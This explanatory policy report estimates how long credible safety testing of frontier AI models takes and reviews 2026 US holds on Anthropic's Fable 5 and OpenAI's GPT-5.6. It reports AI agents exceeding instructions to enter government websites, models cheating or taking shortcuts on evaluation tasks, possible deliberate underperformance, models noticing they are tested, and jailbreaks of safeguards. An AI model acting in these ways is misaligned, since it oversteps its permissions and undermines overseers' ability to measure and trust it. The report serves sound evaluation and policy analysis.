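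OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause covered training and evaluation and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. In its November statement on managing risk, OpenAI said it had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after the Hugging Face break-in. It also said it would stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety was insufficient, 日本時事新聞 reports.

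### Does competition shorten testing?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. People familiar with the process attributed the change to competition, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations can be true. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, but automation can't fully replace the weeks an expert spends trying unexpected ways to misuse a model.

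Within days, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. When OpenAI paused that August, Anthropic did not join it, saying its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first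 in AI safety standoff* (2026).

These clauses show that companies expect competition to affect how careful they can be, but not how long anyone tested a particular model. Release intervals don't show that either, although Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reasonably took the quick arrival of GPT-5.5 as a sign of fierce competition. A company can test one model while it sells another, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation.

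Since the Financial Times report, OpenAI has twice put safety ahead of a launch. Both decisions followed a summer of public incidents, so they may not show what it would do in a calmer year. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI said pausing alone put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for rules that several labs would follow together. Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff in September, though agreement with rivals looked difficult. A legal testing requirement would solve that problem among the companies it covered, because none of them could gain by skipping the test.

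Evidence of rushed testing strengthens the case for a mandate, but it also suggests that a mandate would cause more delay. If a company would otherwise release a model after five days of testing, a 30-day requirement that starts at the same time adds 25 days. If the company would have tested for six weeks anyway, the requirement adds no delay but may also add little safety, unless outside testers find problems that the company's own staff miss. Small updates probably resemble the five-day case more often than new generations do, so a mandate limited to large increases in capability would avoid much of the delay. However, GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an update can be less safe than the model it replaces.

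## How long does credible testing take?

Testers can run a set of automated tasks on a model in a week or two, while a laboratory trial of whether the model helps people do biology takes two months or more. The European Union's guidance is to allow about four weeks for most kinds of test. These times differ so much because the methods measure different things, and a serious assessment uses several of them.

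Testers spend their time on much the same tasks whichever method they use. They need access to the model, often under tight security. They then have to draw out its best performance (called elicitation), since a model that fails only because it lacks the right tools looks safer than it is. Some results mean little without a human comparison group. Testers also have to grade the answers and check how the model reached them. Because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, they usually repeat each test.

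### Automated question sets

The quickest method is an exam, in which testers give the model a fixed set of questions, for example on what went wrong in a virology experiment, and a program compares the answers with a key. Testers can ask all the questions at once, so the machine time is short. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that about 1,000 runs of much longer tasks could in theory finish in roughly a day, and a question set should take no longer. A reasonable estimate for the whole job, including set-up, is two or three days, though evaluators seldom publish a figure.

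Elicitation adds more computing than calendar time. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some techniques that developers report, such as letting a model produce more text while it works, or counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Five attempts use five times as much computing as one but take hardly any longer if they run at the same time.

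Quick benchmarks are good for deciding which models need a closer look. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the voluntary rulebook for general-purpose AI that accompanies the AI Act, uses them this way. A developer may skip outside evaluation of a new model if the model scores no higher on quick benchmarks than one already judged acceptable, raises no new kind of risk, and has no known difference that would make it more dangerous. This would save a month of testing on many small updates. But it might not have caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, the update OpenAI cancelled in September, whose main faults were in its honesty and its respect for instructions, because a developer has to know about such faults before it can count them as a difference.

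### Agent tasks in software, cybersecurity and AI research

An agent is a model that has tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps on its own. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which human professionals have also attempted.

METR first arranges access, which for an unreleased model means setting up security controls and fixing faults in an unfamiliar interface. The staff then try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. They adjust the scaffold until the model no longer fails for irrelevant reasons. Next, the model makes six independent attempts at each task in the main set. Finally, programs and people search the records for cheating, several reviewers settle the doubtful cases, and the analysts calculate a result.

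The whole testing process takes METR at least one to two weeks, although the runs could finish in a day if nothing broke. Most of the remaining time goes to elicitation, restarts, broken tasks and human review. More computing power wouldn't reduce this time much, though more staff might.

METR's publication dates give a rough check on that figure. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results 15 days after the model's release, GPT-5.4 after 36 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 55. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, were still missing after the 8 May update. These gaps include time spent waiting for testing to start, and METR says it has too few people to cover every model. A legal mandate would therefore need more testers as well as a deadline, or the wait for a free team could be longer than the test.

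Rushed testing produces less reliable results. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it cautioned that it had tested the model in a "relatively short time" using only simple scaffolds, and that the model could probably do better with more elicitation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two further checks in its evaluation of GPT-5 that summer. In the first, an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which revealed many instances of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. In the second, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading. Looking only at final scores would have been faster, but it would have counted some of the cheating as success.

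### Longer tasks need longer tests

METR sums up a model's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. To estimate h well, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, including tasks too long for the model.

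METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January that its new task set already had few tasks the latest models could not do. Opus 4.6 came out a few days later with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the margin of error at 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). More weeks with the model would not have narrowed that range much, because METR lacked long tasks.

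In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a harder set of tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, horizons would grow tenfold to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks for a human expert.

Agents typically work several times faster than people, so the model doesn't need seven weeks to attempt such a task. Measuring how long people take is the slow part. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Twenty specialists working full time would finish in four weeks. They can do this before the new model is ready, so it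 need not delay a release, but somebody has to pay for the work in advance and repeat it as models improve.

Errors in these human times also affect the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a model measured at 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A regulator could still use METR's figures to judge whether a new model was a big step up from the last one, but they aren't precise enough for a law that blocked every model above, say, 24 hours.

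Some abilities are also hard to grade automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ability to design useful evaluations matters when testing whether AI can take over AI research, and grading it takes time from the same scarce experts who run the other tests.

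### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teamers usually work without a script. A virologist might spend an afternoon asking a model for help with a procedure, notice where the answers become unusually good, and return the next day with a harder request.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. That averages about 22 hours each, which could have taken three working days if they had all worked at once. Testing takes longer in practice because most experts have other jobs, need time to learn how the model behaves, and write up findings that the developer then wants to reproduce. External testers had several months with GPT-4o, while some testers of o3 reportedly had less than a week.

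Hiring more people shortens red-teaming only up to a point. A hundred people who spend a day each will find many of the same obvious problems, while one expert with three weeks can build on what she learned in the first week and may find an attack that takes a dozen steps. A short test with many people is therefore better at finding common faults than at ruling out ones that are hard to find.

### Stress tests of safeguards

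Here the testers assume the model could do harm and check whether its defenses would stop it. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that bypass the model's refusals. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any forbidden request.

Better safeguards make testing take longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours in the second. Although these figures measure expert work rather than calendar time, they show that a fixed testing period provides less assurance as defenses improve. A day of attacks would have exposed both models, but a week might not have been enough for a model with defenses ten times stronger.

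Anthropic ran a much longer test of a system that screens questions and answers for help with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an improved version, which refused far fewer harmless requests, to public attack for a week in February 2025. After about 3,700 hours of attempts, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

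The two tests used different versions, so the comparison isn't clean, but simple arithmetic makes the result unsurprising. If attackers find a jailbreak at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−rH). With H = 3,000, this chance falls to 5 percent when r is one per 1,000 hours. Two months without a success were therefore still compatible with a jailbreak every thousand hours or so, and a popular model can attract that many hours of attack in a day. (The calculation assumes that the attackers are equally skilled and work independently, which flatters the test, since the best attackers may turn up only after launch.)

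Testing safeguards also takes longer than other methods because the developer usually fixes the weaknesses that testers find. The testers then have to attack again, partly to see whether the fixes created new ones.

### Tests of behavior and honesty

Propensity tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers put the model in a situation where it could lie about its work, exceed its permissions or hide a mistake, then review its actions and, where they can, its written reasoning. They need many runs because serious misconduct may be rare, and many scenarios because a model that is honest about code may not be honest about a missing file. Two to four weeks is a plausible estimate for a thorough round, but evaluators publish even less about how long these tests take than they do for other kinds.

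Testing may also take longer if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no flagrant misconduct in its preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment.

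Apollo could have used more time, for instance to build scenarios that the model was less likely to recognize as tests, but time alone may not solve the problem. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough, partly because models can recognize that they are being tested. Some of the worst risks also arise while a developer's staff are using a model internally, long before release, and others depend on how well the developer monitors its models. A test of the finished product could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in in July, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

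Apollo would gain business from such an arrangement, but it is right about the break-in. Its argument is a problem for some supporters of mandates as well as for opponents, because doubling the length of a test at the end of development would double the possible delay and still miss what happened earlier.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures the danger most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one the AI and the other ordinary resources, and compare how well they do.

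*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone, without instruction, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off.

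Very few people in either group finished the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Finished the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AI group got further through the steps of most tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis added after seeing the data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

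So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it needed many more participants to detect even a doubling. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 percent to 12 percent. A larger trial would not necessarily take longer, but it would require more laboratory benches.

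The eight weeks are hard to shorten because cells take time to grow. To pass the cell task, participants had to transfer a growing culture to fresh containers three successive times and keep more than 85 percent of the cells alive, which takes many days however good the advice. Analysis and writing took almost six months more, from the last session on 22 August 2025 to the paper's date of 18 February 2026. By then all three companies had newer models. A regulator could ask for the main result within days, but with recruitment and analysis included, a trial that starts when a model is finished will still take longer than OpenAI's average interval between releases.

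Trials run on computers cost far less but are less realistic. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code with or without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, though it made no clear difference on a virology test that asked for long written answers. The two trials are consistent, because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But a regulator who had seen only the computer trial would have been much more alarmed than one who had seen both.

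That result shows that a short test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as let a dangerous model through, which is the error usually assumed. Under a mandate that requires a pass, wrongly failing a model would delay its release by more time than a longer test would have taken.

### The EU's four weeks

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives the most specific official guidance on testing time. Developers who sign it must give test teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. For most risks and methods, the code suggests "at least 20 business days" (four weeks). This figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum. A developer could defend a shorter period for a routine test, and a new method might need longer.

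Twenty business days would just fit within the 30 calendar days of Trump's June order, but not within the 14 days that industry officials had asked for in May. Those 14 days would have been enough for METR's agent tasks if nothing went wrong.

The code treats time as one of several things that testers need. Where appropriate, they should also get:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that its refusals don't hide its abilities;
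- its written reasoning and its internal signals;
- earlier test results and relevant information about the training data;
- enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them;
- engineers who can fix software faults.

Several of these resources save time. Testers without access to a version of the model without safeguards may spend days getting around refusals before the test can start. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same resources, subject to security checks. The developer may not store or study their test prompts without permission, because it could use them to prepare its next model for the test.

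The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for qualified outside evaluators. The search and the test would take eight weeks if done one after the other. But developers are expected under the code to search early, which they can do while the model is still in training.

The 20 days cover the evaluation only, not repairs or a second round.

### What counts as credible

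People who disagree about how long testing takes often want different things from it. An official who wants to know whether a new model is much better at hacking than the last one can probably have an answer in two weeks. Someone who wants to be sure that the safeguards will withstand the public's attempts to bypass them, or that the model behaves well when it doesn't detect a test, may still not be sure after three months. Sacks's claim that a 30-day review would delay nothing is easier to defend if the review only checks for a jump in hacking ability, which is roughly the purpose of the June order. A law that bars models from the market if they fail, as Sexton proposes, would need stronger evidence, because a wrong result could let a dangerous model through or block a harmless one.

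The American and British government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 cautioned in their joint report of December 2024 that they had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have widened their findings.

Some researchers expect the necessary time to grow. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum test period before a company may use a new model even internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The period would increase because more capable models may show problems that short tests struggle to bring out, such as those that emerge when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time, or the model remembers earlier work. This is a personal proposal and its figures are not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, since a one-week test won't reveal a fault that appears only in the third week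 of continuous work.

Secrecy can also limit how far outsiders trust a test, however long it takes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to evidence about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers could not have checked that evidence even if METR had spent another month on the assessment.

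### An example schedule

Different teams can run most of the tests at the same time, so testing takes as long as the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, not the sum of all the tests' durations. The figures below are invented, except the one for agent tasks, which is the upper end of METR's usual range.

| Work | Working days | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 3 | When the developer hands over the model |
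| Question sets | 2 | After set-up |
| Agent tasks, including review | 10 | After set-up |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 | After set-up |
| Attacks on safeguards (10), repair (5), second attack (4) | 19 | After set-up |
| Behavior and honesty tests | 12 | After set-up |
| Joint report | 3 | After all the tests |

One team doing everything in turn would need 59 working days, or about twelve weeks. With separate teams, the total is

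3 + max(2, 10, 10, 19, 12) + 3 = 25 working days,

or five weeks. Speeding up the agent tasks would save nothing, since the testers would still be waiting for the second attack on the safeguards. If the first attack found nothing to repair, the longest test would be the one for behavior, and the total would fall to 18 days.

If the developer would have waited four weeks to release the finished model anyway, the five-week schedule adds one week of delay, and the schedule without repairs adds none.

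The tests can run side by side only if there are enough people to run them. If one team had to do the agent tasks and the behavior tests one after the other, those would take 22 days and the total would rise to 28 days. Such delays are likely, because CAISI has a budget of $15 million and several developers release models every few weeks.

An uplift trial would extend testing to about eleven weeks, even if the researchers had recruited all the participants beforehand. Eight weeks in the laboratory and two for analysis would take 50 working days, so the total would be 3 + 50 + 3 = 56 working days. All the other tests would finish in the first five weeks. Requiring a new laboratory trial for every model would therefore delay releases much longer than requiring only the other tests in the table. Researchers could instead run such trials on models already on the market and use the results to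 interpret quicker tests of new ones, though those results would soon be out of date.

The table below gives typical durations for one round of each method. The durations for question sets and behavior tests are rough estimates, and the rest are based on the evaluations described above.

| Method | Typical duration | What a shorter test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Two or three days | Set-up faults that make the model look weaker, and variation between attempts |
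| Agent tasks | At least one to two weeks | Cheating, and abilities that appear only with better tools |
| Expert red-teaming | Less than a week to several months | Forms of misuse that take an expert weeks to work out |
| Stress tests of safeguards | Hours for a weak system, two months or more for a strong one | Rare universal jailbreaks |
| Behavior and honesty tests | Two to four weeks | Rare misconduct, and how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test |
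| Laboratory uplift trials | Eight weeks, plus recruitment and analysis | Whether people can complete the later steps of a long procedure |

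## What happened when US releases were held up in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government twice kept a leading AI model from most of its users, once for 19 days and once for 13. No law required either model to pass a test before release, so neither case involved mandatory testing. They are still the best American evidence of how long officials and a developer need to agree on a release, and of what customers do in the meantime.

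| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the hold | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the model |
| Form | Export-control order | Request to the company |
| Customers with access | None | About 20 organisations at first |
| Public access | 1 July | 9 July |
| Length | 19 days | 13 days |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

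Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what followed as a 24-hour scramble. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

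The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script that queried Fable every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also argued that the flaws Fable had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic wrote that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

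Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). But Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get around the safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of national security risk that would prompt government action in any other industry. That is a fair point about the underlying model, which Anthropic itself considered too good at hacking to release without safeguards. On this jailbreak, the public evidence favors Anthropic, though Rasser notes that much about the government's technical case was still unclear in late July.

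The models came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

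The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Fable's users then get an answer from the older Opus 4.8. This drawback continued after the suspension ended, and a count of the days of delay leaves it out.

Because Fable was already on sale, the case can't show how much testing would delay a release. It does give a rough idea of how long repairs take, which would sometimes add to the wait if a mandate required models to pass. The repair, retest and extensive negotiation between Anthropic and the government took 18 days. A more serious fault could take much longer, and most faults would get less attention from a cabinet secretary than this one did.

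The suspension also weakens the case that testing before release would prevent sudden stoppages after it. The government had taken part in weeks of testing and still pulled the model three days after launch. Mandatory testing would change this only if passing the test limited what officials could do afterwards. Rasser proposes a statutory review agency with its own emergency powers, designed for proportionate remedies. In its protest, Anthropic also called for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

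### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is closer to a pre-release test. After the company showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's abilities, two White House offices, for cybersecurity and science policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet, so the model had no criteria to meet.

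It was also unclear whose approval OpenAI needed. Lutnick called Altman on 24 June, after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, and warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder. Two days later OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 organisations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the approval process, in which OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback.

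OpenAI complied with the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. When Axios reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." This was legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its best model overnight and had little reason to risk going ahead without permission.

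Altman sounded much happier on launch day. In an interview with CNBC (2026), he called the process productive and the government's technical capability "impressive". He said OpenAI either fixed what the testers found or explained why it thought the behavior was good, and that it made "many changes" as a result. He expected the next review to go more smoothly and thought government testing was good as long as it was understandable, fair and quick.

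Altman credited the government testers with finding real problems, two weeks after he had called the staggered release "not our preferred long term model". His account is some evidence that a government test can be more than a formality, though he had a reason to be generous because he would soon need the same officials' goodwill for his next model. He also didn't describe the changes, as Fortune (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell whether they removed serious dangers or small annoyances.

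The government's request added at most 13 days of delay. Judging by its complaints, OpenAI probably would have released the model on 26 June and carried on testing afterwards. But the added delay could have been shorter, because OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the wide launch and gave its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release. If it would have done the extra testing and phased the release without the request, the request added almost no delay.

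More testing time does not always produce a clearer answer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was inconclusive because the model so often found shortcuts to the right answer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if the shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

### Did customers move to Chinese models?

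If the administration wanted to beat China, Stamos said of the Fable order, "this is about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Many people found support for him in figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to hundreds of different models through one account. It publishes how many tokens (the chunks of text in which developers measure and bill usage) each model processes. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, used this data to calculate weekly shares for June:

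| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The post concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of market share after the order, mostly to GLM, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), but that loss is measured from the week Fable came out. Measured from the previous week, Anthropic lost 1.5 points, while the market grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion. Anthropic's weekly traffic therefore rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, even though its best model was switched off for the whole of the last week.

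The government wasn't holding back any of Google's models, but Google lost about 30 percent of its share between the first week of June and the last, while Anthropic lost about 8 percent. Something other than the order was causing customers to switch.

The most likely cause is GLM-5.2 itself, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June, four days after the order. It ranked second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long coding tasks, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Training a model of that size takes more than four days, so it would have come out that week whatever happened to Fable.

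Daily figures in *Quantitative Analysis* help to separate the effect of losing Fable from that of GLM-5.2's announcement. Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion tokens a day before the order. (That is nearly 2 percent of the total, so the zeros in the table are wrong and the row seems to count only GLM-5.2.) On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable, it handled 50 billion. The next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, the older model's traffic jumped to 231 billion, and the day after that it reached 345 billion. Programmers evidently turned to GLM when there was a new version to try, not when Fable disappeared. Some of them may still have been looking for a replacement for Fable, but the figures don't show why they switched.

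The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei made the largest claim, in a report that KrASIA published in English as *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. In the last week of June, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than double the figure for the end of May and 78 percent more than American models. These totals include customers from any country, so they can't show how much of the rise came from American firms.

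Chinese models had also been gaining for a long time. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that they accounted for about 2 percent of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025. Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that they had 61 percent of tokens by late February 2026, more than three months before the order. Nikkei's figures for the end of June imply 64 percent of the American and Chinese total. The February figure may use a slightly different base, and the share fluctuated in between, but it is hard to see an effect of the holds in a change from 61 to 64 percent.

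Price explains much of the longer trend. Nikkei reports that GLM and Moonshot's Kimi cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models. Its main American example is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which moved much of its work to these two models because of rising fees. The move and other steps nearly halved Coinbase's AI spending. Digital Today links the gap between Chinese and American usage to American companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions. The saving on a whole task can be smaller than the saving per token, since GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens in one comparison and GPT-5.5 only 16,000.

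Nikkei does give one reason to blame the government. It reports that the risk of a sudden shutdown led more companies to adopt Chinese models. This is plausible, because nobody else can switch off an open-weight model that a company runs on its own machines. But the report doesn't include how many companies did so for that reason rather than to save money.

Data from another routing service, run by the software company Vercel, provide a check that covers spending as well as tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows that Fable was popular before it became unavailable. Within four days, customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending through the service fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, about where it had been in April. But total spending grew by 27 percent, so customers spent about 19 percent more on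 Anthropic's models in June than in May. Open-weight models processed 29 percent of all tokens in June, up from 11 percent in April, but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending. Customers mostly moved cheap, high-volume work to them.

Both services are small, and their users are not typical. Anthropic's share of tokens in June was 32 percent on Vercel but below 21 percent on OpenRouter in every week of the month. Neither service's data include purchases by people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, or by businesses that buy directly from the developer. If Sacra's figure of $140 million a year is OpenRouter's revenue and comes from its usual fee of about 5 percent, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it on all models. Anthropic alone was taking in about $46 billion a year at its second-quarter rate.

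No comparable evidence exists for GPT-5.6. The OpenRouter table stops on 29 June, three days into the preview, and OpenAI's share was rising at the time.

### Anthropic's revenue

A large loss of customers should appear in the accounts Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the November filing that revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter. That quarter included all but the last day of the suspension, and its revenue was about 144 percent higher than the first quarter's. Revenue rose another 47 percent in the third quarter, to $17 billion.

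Revenue grew fastest in the quarter that contained the suspension, which doesn't fit a large loss from it. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that revenue barely grew between July and September, but Fable was back on sale by then. Customers who left in June could have reduced later growth, but Nolan's account of the filing mentions no effect from the suspension, only that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

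A small loss could easily go unnoticed in these totals. At the quarter's average rate, Anthropic took in about $2.3 billion in 18 days. If the suspension had cost it 5 percent of that (an invented figure), the loss would have been about $115 million, or 1 percent of the quarter's revenue. Nobody could detect a loss that size in a company whose sales more than doubled in three months. Any loss was also probably small, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

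The suspension may have mattered more as a warning to investors. Anthropic cautions in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list even hypothetical risks in such documents, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic had already lost revenue.

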